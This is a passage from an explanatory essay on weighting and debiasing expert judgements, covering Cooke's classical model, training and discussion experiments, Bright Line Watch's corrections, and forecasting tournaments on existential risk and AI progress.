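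Suppose 15 experts have answered ten seed questions. For each question, a computer randomly reassigns the 15 answers among the experts, so each "scrambled" expert ends up with ten answers, mostly from different people. The analyst scores the scrambled panel and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the real experts' scores differ only because of distraction, tiredness or the luck of the questions, they should resemble the scores of a typical scrambled panel.

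The example of experts A and B, from the explanation of the classical model, shows why shuffling changes the scores. With counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 for A and 4, 1, 2, 3 for B, their average accuracy is about 0.42, nearly all of it due to A. If they swap answers to some of the questions, the counts might become 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 3, 2. The scores are then 0.10 and 0.014, and the average drops to 0.06. The panel's answers are the same, but some of B's misses now count against A.

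Cooke and colleagues ran this test on their 49 panels. The real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in 20 cases, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. Many panels therefore have real differences in skill that last from one seed question to the next, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may be enough to explain the results on about a fifth of the panels.

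The lowest scores on the real panels were even harder to explain by luck than the highest ones. Seed questions may therefore be more useful for identifying very poor judges to exclude than for choosing one expert to give all the weight.

Cooke and colleagues go further and treat the result as refuting the view that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That does not follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions measure the difference too poorly to be useful. In that case equal weights can still be the better choice, as they were for the two experts with error variances of 1 and 1.5.

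Related seed questions can also make experts appear to differ in skill. If a mistaken view of energy prices makes an economist miss five questions, the real panel contains one very poor record, but shuffling spreads those misses among several people. The real panel would then differ from the shuffled ones even if the economist was as good as anyone else on other subjects.

Even when experts do differ in accuracy, the errors they share may matter more. Nane and Cooke looked at where each true value fell within each expert's distribution on the 2018 ice-sheet panel. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the true value was at about the 95% quantile or higher for 18 of the 20 experts. These figures reflect whether experts were too high or too low, so they would not identify an expert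 whose ranges were too narrow but missed equally often on both sides. Still, changing the weights among those 18 experts would not have corrected their shared error on that question.

### Can seed questions stand in for the target?

Bolger and Rowe (2014) argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because substantive expertise is difficult to measure reliably and validly. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures what the decision requires. Their argument covers any scheme in which an outsider imposes weights on the experts, not only Cooke's.

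Cooke (2015), replying under the same title, objected that extensive public data on experts' performance had played no role in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in the subtitle of *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

Cooke is right that data should settle the question of reliability, but the data are mixed. The shuffling test showed lasting differences between experts, but the weights on the ice-sheet panel changed completely with the choice of questions. Cross-validation cannot establish validity, meaning whether accuracy on seed questions carries over to target questions, because it uses only seed questions. Only seed questions have known answers, and an expert may be good at judging quantities that somebody has already measured but poor at judging those that nobody can measure.

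Most of the favourable evidence also comes from the method's developers and their collaborators. Cooke carried out the half-splits and co-wrote the 2017 and 2021 analyses, including the shuffling test. Mazzuchi worked on the 62-study test and later co-wrote the 2021 paper. Results from both Clemen and the team of Lin and Cheng were less favourable, though their technique may be part of the reason. Cooke and his colleagues have published their data, so sceptics can repeat the calculations, but new data from independent teams are scarce.

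*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), an independent study from Newcastle University, compared equal weighting, the classical model and SHELF in an elicitation for a clinical trial. SHELF and the classical model performed best, and every method of combining the experts' judgements did better than picking one expert at random. This is encouraging both for weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions and for having them discuss their judgements, but one elicitation cannot show which method is generally better.

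Forecasting tournaments provide separate evidence that past accuracy can identify better judges. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that small crowds of superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, keep their advantage across different systems for collecting forecasts. Colson and Cooke point out that selecting superforecasters in the US intelligence tournament amounted to giving 98% of the participants zero weight. But the organisers could choose from more than 3,000 people and test them on the same kind of current events they would later forecast. An analyst with eight toxicologists and an afternoon for seed questions has far less evidence for choosing among them.

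Researchers could run the kind of experiment that Bolger and Rowe want by giving panels target questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, and fixing both sets of weights in advance. The experiment would have to be large to detect small differences. By Cooke's calculations, five panels with ten such questions each would be enough to tell a perfectly calibrated pool from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. If those ranges contained the truth 80% of the time, the experiment would need about 90 panels.

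## How much bias do question formats, training and discussion remove?

Weighting experts by their scores reduces the influence of poor judges, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgement, and good judges are scarce on many panels. Colson and Cooke scored 320 experts from the 33 professional studies of 2006 to 2015, and only 87 (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. If all 320 had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have fallen below that level by chance, but 233 did. About a third of the experts scored less than 0.0001, and about a fifth of the panels had no expert above 0.05.

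A low score for an expert's quantiles doesn't identify the error. The ranges may be too narrow, or the estimates may all be too high, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. To measure a remedy's effect, researchers also need a comparison group that answers the same questions without it, because people often improve just by thinking again or reading the news in the meantime.

### Changing the question

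The way an analyst asks for a range affects how wide it is. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes several experiments that show this. Soll and Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave a lower and an upper limit separately, with 90% confidence in each, than when they gave a single 80% range. Hu and Simmons (2023) call this improvement slight. Separate limits may help because people search their memory twice, once for each limit. Budescu and Du found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide.

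If people are better at some confidence levels than others, it may help to let experts choose their own. The four-step question that IDEA uses for quantities does this. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared it with a three-point version, in which the expert gives two limits and a best guess but the analyst sets the confidence level. Their three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts, covered rates of infectious disease and populations of marine invertebrates. On average, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points.

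Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies used different experts and questions. The second and third studies compared the two formats directly, and the four-step question did better by 0.61 on Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

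Mandel and colleagues later tested the format's rule that the limits come before the best guess. In three online experiments, 550 members of the public answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. A randomly chosen half gave their best guess first, and the rest gave it last. The order did not significantly affect the accuracy of the best guess in eight of nine comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the evidence for the rule was unimpressive.

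Their data support the rule a little more than that. People who gave the limits first had smaller average errors in all nine comparisons, typically about 20 percentage points instead of 22. Pooling the experiments gives an effect of 0.285, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.45, so a small benefit seems more likely than none. An analyst who needs the limits anyway loses nothing by asking for them first, but one who wants only a best guess would have to ask three more questions for a small gain.

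The order had no detectable effect on the ranges themselves. After conversion to the 80% level, the ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time, even though the original ranges were about 42 points wide on a scale of 100. People can therefore remain clearly overconfident when they choose their own confidence level. Because everyone in these experiments chose their own, the results can't show whether a fixed level would have been worse.

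IDEA's rough conversion can add some overconfidence. If an expert's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the conversion turns a calibrated 70% range into a "90%" range that contains the truth only 82% of the time. This explains little of the shortfall in the experiments, where average confidence was about 74% and the ranges were stretched only slightly. The added overconfidence matters more to a safety regulator who needs the 95% quantile.

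Another approach is to ask people to consider why they might be wrong. Hu and Simmons cite experiments in which prompts to consider the alternative reduced overconfidence. In a version by Herzog and Hertwig, people made an estimate, imagined that it was wrong, thought of reasons why, and then made another. The average of their two estimates was more accurate than that of a comparison group who simply estimated twice, so looking for reasons helped more than a second try alone.

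### Training and teams

The largest experiment on training and teamwork was part of the US intelligence tournament. The Good Judgment Project, the research group that won the tournament, randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of online training. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years.

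The training taught forecasters to

1. ask how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances;
2. average several opinions, either other people's or their own;
3. use mathematical and statistical models where these were suitable;
4. watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution.

They also took a test in which they stated how sure they were of each answer and then found out how often they had been right.

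Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence by taking the average probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they each considered most likely, and subtracting how often those outcomes occurred.

| Condition | Average confidence | How often correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
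| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mainly by making them less sure of themselves, and this effect was statistically significant. Teamwork mainly made people right more often, and untrained teams did not differ significantly from untrained individuals in overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues had reported in 2014, using data from the tournament's first two years, that training and teamwork improved individual forecasts.

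The benefits of the training did not fade over the following months, which is surprising because longer courses had done less well. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of training and then 22 one-hour test sessions, while Stone and Opel used six two-hour sessions. Both courses helped somewhat, but the improvement faded with time and carried over poorly to other tasks.

Random assignment makes the Good Judgment Project's evidence much stronger than most in this field, but the gains from training were small in absolute terms. Even the untrained individuals were overconfident by only 4.3 points, compared with about 9 in an earlier review of the literature. The experiment measured what training adds under favourable conditions, because everyone in the tournament had clear questions, had to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, and received regular scores. Training might reduce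 overconfidence more in a panel of toxicologists who meet once, but they would get no scores afterwards to keep them careful.

The effect of teamwork is also hard to attribute to discussion alone. Team members received advice on working well together, appeared on different leaderboards from people who worked alone, and received their team's median score on any question they skipped. Any of these could have affected how carefully they forecast.

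A small average error can also hide a large one at the extremes. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but they were right in only 84% of those cases. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The drop in accuracy near 100% appeared in all four conditions, so neither training nor teamwork removed it. Practice didn't remove it either, since forecasters with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. Being wrong 16% of the time would be disastrous for engineers who say they are certain a dam will hold.

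### Feedback between rounds

Rowe and Wright reviewed the research on Delphi in 1999, and others have done so since. According to Hanea and colleagues' summary of the findings, accuracy sometimes improves between rounds, but convergence among the experts does not guarantee improvement.

Researchers can easily mistake convergence for improvement, because agreement makes the average expert more accurate even if the panel learns nothing. Suppose five experts estimate that a repair will take 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 days, and the true answer is 80. Their individual errors average 14 days, and the panel's average of 70 days is 10 too low. After seeing one another's numbers, each expert moves halfway to the average, so the estimates become 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Their individual errors now average 10 days, but the panel's average is still 70, so a decision-maker who uses that average gains nothing.

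Sharing numbers alone can improve the average if the better-informed experts keep their estimates while the others revise theirs. If the expert who said 80 days had kept that estimate, the average would have risen to 71. Hearing that expert's reasons could lead the others to revise further, but a persuasive argument can also be wrong.

A study of feedback should therefore report whether the pooled answer improved, whether the individual experts improved, and what the feedback contained. If experts receive only medians, the study cannot show what happens when they explain their reasoning.

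### Discussion in the IDEA tournament

The IDEA team collected its own data in the US intelligence tournament. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, first alone and then again after an online discussion in groups of about ten. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants had better average Brier scores after the discussion. Most of those who changed their minds moved towards what actually happened. Participants also became more confident, giving narrower intervals around their best estimates.

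These results suggest that discussion helps, but no group gave two estimates without a discussion in between. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could have come from estimating twice. More news may also have been available by the time of the second estimate. And because the comparison uses individual scores, some of the gain may have come from participants moving towards their group's average, as the five experts did.

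Among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, those who wrote more comments, posted more links and viewed more of other people's links had better Brier scores. This correlation would arise if discussion helps, but it would also arise if keen, well-informed people both forecast better and post more.

How active participants were in the discussion had no significant relationship with the width of their intervals. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that participants became more confident from seeing other members' intervals, rather than from learning anything in the discussion. If so, some of the extra confidence was unjustified. An analyst could avoid this effect and keep the benefit of discussion by sharing the members' reasons but withholding their intervals until the second estimates are in.

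After taking the outcomes into account, the researchers found that members' answers were about as strongly correlated after the discussion as before it, which is evidence against groupthink. The final estimates were anonymous and the discussion took place online, so a committee that meets in person under a forceful chair might behave differently.

The tournament also tested whether good forecasters stay good. The organisers put the best performers from one year into a separate group the next year, without telling them. This group did better than the others each year, but not significantly. Within that group, Cooke's performance weights scored slightly better than equal weights in 2013–14, but this difference was not significant either, and the researchers had used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

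The Good Judgment Project partly makes up for the missing comparison group because it randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, and untrained people were right more often in teams. A cleaner test of IDEA would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would simply estimate twice, the second would see everyone's estimates before estimating again, and the third would see the estimates and discuss them first. Researchers could then separately measure the effects of reconsidering, seeing others' estimates and discussing the reasons for them.

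### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An analyst can adjust experts' answers for a known bias instead of trying to change how they think. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, adjusts its experts' forecasts for pessimism. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked forecasts of 69 bad events, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. An average of 254 experts forecast each event. They gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of the events happened.

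Little fitted a curve relating the experts' probabilities to how often the events occurred, then used it to adjust the forecasts. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Forecast | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Little compares these scores with the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. A harder baseline is to answer 22% every time, the share of such events that happen. That would score 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, as good as the experts' uncorrected median. The corrected median did much better, so the experts knew which events were more likely but put the probabilities too high.

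The experts exaggerated probabilities in the middle of the range the most. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, but 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. Little's curve therefore lowers a median of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%, while leaving the highest forecasts almost unchanged. Subtracting the average bias of 23 points from every forecast would have turned a forecast of 10% into a negative number and made the forecasts too optimistic about dangers the experts were right to expect.

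The true improvement is probably smaller than the measured one, because Little measured it on the same 69 events used to fit the curve. Many of these events also depended on the same politicians and elections, so the 69 events provide less evidence than unrelated ones would.

A correction also depends on the lean staying about the same. Suppose an analyst subtracts a measured lean of m points from a forecast that is now b points too high. The remaining error is the difference between b and m, which is smaller than b only if

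b > m/2.

Correcting for the measured lean of 23 points helps as long as the experts are still more than 11.5 points too pessimistic. If they are only 5 points too pessimistic, the correction makes them 18 points too optimistic. The lean could shrink like this if the political situation has worsened, or if experts have read about their own pessimism and already lowered their forecasts. The lean does vary, and in October 2024 it was 33 points, with an average forecast of 44% when only 11% of the events happened.

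Bright Line Watch still uses the correction, and its corrected forecasts often agree with those of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) found the two broadly consistent. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 experts estimated the chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. Their corrected forecast was 14%, close to the 17% on Metaculus. The forecasts differed more on whether an official would tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The corrected forecast was no higher than 24%, while the Metaculus forecast was 45%. Either the correction went too far or the Metaculus forecasters were too pessimistic, and the outcome of one event will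 not show which.

The method only works when past answers can be compared with outcomes. In the same survey, experts also estimated how likely each attempt to weaken democracy was to succeed if somebody made it. Bright Line Watch suspects that these estimates are also too pessimistic, but left them uncorrected because it had no past estimates of this kind to check. Analysts who ask about a new chemical or an unprecedented accident usually face the same problem.

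An analyst without data on past outcomes can still correct contradictory estimates. If an engineer gives a dam a 70% chance of holding and, later in the questionnaire, a 50% chance of failing, the two add up to 120%. The analyst can replace them with the closest pair that adds up to 100%, which is 60% and 40%. Mandel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which this kind of adjustment, applied to sets of four related probabilities, improved accuracy by a Cohen's d of 0.96, a large effect. But the method cannot detect errors in estimates that are already consistent, such as 90% and 10% for a dam that is about to fail.

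### Biases that remain

| Remedy | Bias addressed | Measured effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each limit separately | Overconfidence | Slight reduction | Experiments with comparison groups |
| Let experts choose their confidence level | Overconfidence | 0.61 on Cohen's d (0.04 to 1.18), but 80% ranges still contained the truth only 68% of the time | Two small comparisons with experts |
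| Ask for limits before the best guess | Anchoring | 0.285 on Cohen's d for best guesses, no detectable effect on ranges | Three randomised experiments with the public |
| Give an hour of training | Overconfidence | From 4.3 to 2.0 points | Large randomised experiment with volunteers who received regular scores |
| Put forecasters in teams | Gaps in individual knowledge | Correct 62.9% of the time instead of 60.7% | Same experiment, but teams also had different advice and incentives |
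| Return answers between Delphi rounds | Noise and misunderstandings | Answers converge, accuracy sometimes improves | Several reviews, with mixed results |
| Discuss between IDEA estimates | Misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge | Most participants' Brier scores improved | 150 participants, no comparison group |
| Correct for a measured lean | Shared pessimism | Brier score of the median fell from 0.17 to 0.10 | 69 related events, used for both fitting and scoring |
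| Make related probabilities consistent | Contradictory answers | 0.96 on Cohen's d | One experiment |

There is little evidence that any of these remedies removes assumptions that a whole panel shares. Discussion can spread only what somebody on the panel already knows or is willing to suggest. On the ice-sheet question, 18 of the 20 experts gave estimates that were far too low, so the other two would have had to persuade the rest that their estimates were wrong. Advice to consider how often similar events have happened might help, but the Good Judgment Project measured its training as a whole, so the effect of that advice alone is unknown. Bright Line Watch did reduce a shared error, but only because it had the outcomes of dozens of similar events.

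The evidence on motivated answers is even weaker, because these experiments gave people little reason to slant their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a fixed sum for staying the year and ranked them by accuracy, and few of them are likely to have had a personal stake in who won an election in Taiwan. Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether discussion works as well among people who want status or have information to protect. IDEA's anonymous second estimate makes it easier to disagree with a colleague, but it does not reduce the incentive to overstate the risk for a volcanologist who expects to be blamed for a missed eruption and never for a false alarm.

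## Does a good short-term record carry over to distant or unprecedented events?

Seed questions and forecasting tournaments measure skill on questions whose answers are soon known. Analysts then rely on the best performers for questions whose answers will be known later or never. This requires little extrapolation for next year's rainfall but a lot for the chance that humanity dies out this century, because nobody has a record of predicting events like extinction.

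Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which forecasts of existential risk are more accurate. Suppose one group gives human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 6%. If humanity survives, the first group will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 94%. The ratio is only 1.05, so survival would barely favour the first group. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of such risks. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and near-term events that can stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find.

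### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

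The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later debated them in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, they also tried bonuses for participants who gave persuasive reasons and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

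People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. That is weak evidence that the risks are low, because predicting what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting what will happen. If the colleagues share a mistake, the bonus for predicting their forecasts rewards people who predict that mistake.

In the earlier US intelligence tournament, most people who revised their forecasts after a discussion moved towards what actually happened. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the people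 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

### Accuracy by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

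Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

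Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

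The AI questions went worst. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top AI score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
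| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much, and the median expert 60 times as much.

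The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The two groups' overall scores may therefore have been nearly equal partly because of the mix of questions. A larger share of AI questions would have favoured the experts.

### Does a good record favour one answer?

The institute also found that the more accurate participants did not hold different views about the century ahead. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was significant.

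An official who consulted only the best forecasters to settle the dispute would therefore get much the same range of answers. Short-run skill might still be useful for long-run questions, because accurate forecasters could be better judges of extinction risk even if they disagree about it. Only outcomes could show which of them were right.

The test could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be significant at the 5% level. A score from 38 questions, several of them related, measures skill imperfectly, and this shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

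observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the score's variance that reflects skill).

If skill accounted for a quarter of the variance in the scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, close to the smallest correlation the tournament could detect. The data are evidence against a strong link between accuracy and either optimism or pessimism, but not against a weak one.

### A panel that answers every month

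In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month for at least three years. Unlike a single tournament, it can show how people respond to being wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

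For most quantities, the panelists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The organisers state in advance what will settle each question, and they tie part of the pay to a proper scoring rule. Some questions have answers within months and others ask about 2040, so researchers will be able to compare the long-run views of panelists who were accurate on the short-term questions with those of the other panelists.

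Experts disagreed widely in the first surveys. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to the uncertainty each expert expressed. Forecasts differed little by kind of expertise, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts.

Several outcomes have since occurred, most of them earlier than forecast. The table combines results from two of the institute's reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, with a comparison from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Todd (2026), a writer and LEAP panelist.

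| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
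| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath result is stronger evidence than the programming result, because AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than three years early. A reader of the institute's post on programming pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The previous best four systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of five runs from about 12% to 62%.

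Todd's comparison also covers only a selection of forecasts, so it can't show what share of all forecasts were too slow. He includes some that were not. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. Although they had obvious motives to exaggerate, they were more accurate than most of the people an analyst would have chosen for their independence.

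### The mathematics that came early

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054, although the survey's answers depend partly on how the question is worded.

The panelists in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were bolder. In August and September 2025, 277 experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

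In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He found it with the company's AI system, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI also seems to have solved another of the seven, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, Todd reports, though nobody had formally validated that solution when he wrote in October.

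An early success does not by itself refute a forecast of 60% by 2040. But if the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% a year, and only about a 7% chance of success by November 2026. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

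### How far the panel has moved

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, on how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

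Superforecasters had expected less progress than experts, but they revised their forecasts about twice as much, and on some questions they now expect more progress than experts do. For example, their median year for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. Willingness to revise may be the part of their skill that carries over best to a new subject, but a single repeated question isn't enough to establish that, and nobody will know for years whether their new answers are better.

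### Why the forecasts were too slow

Experts, superforecasters and the public erred in the same direction on AI, which suggests a shared blind spot. Todd says one of his own was expecting a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

The forecasters of 2022 were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so any blind spot they had was narrower than a general failure to imagine technological change. If an analyst had corrected all their forecasts for excessive caution, much as Bright Line Watch corrects its experts' forecasts for pessimism, the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts would have become less accurate.

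There is better evidence that forecasters gave too little weight to steady exponential growth. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the 2022 participants' forecasts of annual growth in AI training spending with estimates by the research group Epoch. Superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11% and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over eight years, spending would grow 2.3-fold at 11% a year, 10-fold at 34%, and 180-fold at 91.4%.

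The forecasts for software tasks show a similar pattern. At the time of LEAP's April 2026 survey, the longest task was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a little more than one doubling in eight months. Reaching eight hours would take only 1.2 more doublings, but the median expert did not expect that until 2030. These medians imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect this, such as limits on money or electricity, but similar expectations had already proved wrong several times.

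Todd admits to a related mistake about benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The choice of scale makes a large difference over several years. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in one year, a forecaster who adds five points a year will predict 35% after five more years. One who assumes that the odds of a correct answer keep growing at the same rate will multiply them by 19/9 each year and predict 82%.

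Following a trend therefore requires judgement, because the forecaster must choose both the scale and the starting date. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. This was reasonable given two plausible trends, but the forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

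Success at forecasting trends may not carry over to other subjects either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) cites as evidence a well-known scenario for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted chatbots, AI assistants and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, and neither happened as he described. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that nobody can forecast them by extrapolating trends.

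Some of the experts whom Alexander consulted deny that there is anything to explain. The results they have to account for are fewer than they look, because the same AI systems raise the scores on many benchmarks at once. Take the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament. If they were independent, the evidence that the experts had the better view of AI would be the product of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities:

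(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65.

A ratio of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence, but the ratio falls to between 2 and 4 to 1 if one cause produced all four outcomes, because they then count roughly as one question. The true ratio is probably closer to the lower figures. The AI results are therefore a poor basis for ranking forecasters, because anyone who happened to expect fast progress in general would have done well on every question.

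These results are better grounds for thinking that the typical forecast was too slow. Outcomes exceeded the medians from 2022, from 2025 and, on revenue and mathematics, from 2026. If all the forecasts made in one year count as a single coin toss, three such results in a row would happen by luck one time in eight. That alone would be unremarkable, but several of the misses were enormous, and the medians imply the same premature slowdown each time. Underweighting the trend explains these errors better than bad luck or a general failure of imagination does.

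### What the questions for 2030 could show

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. Researchers can then test directly whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the best forecasters over eight years differ from the others in their views about extinction. LEAP will add a similar test with more people, more AI questions and repeated answers from each person.

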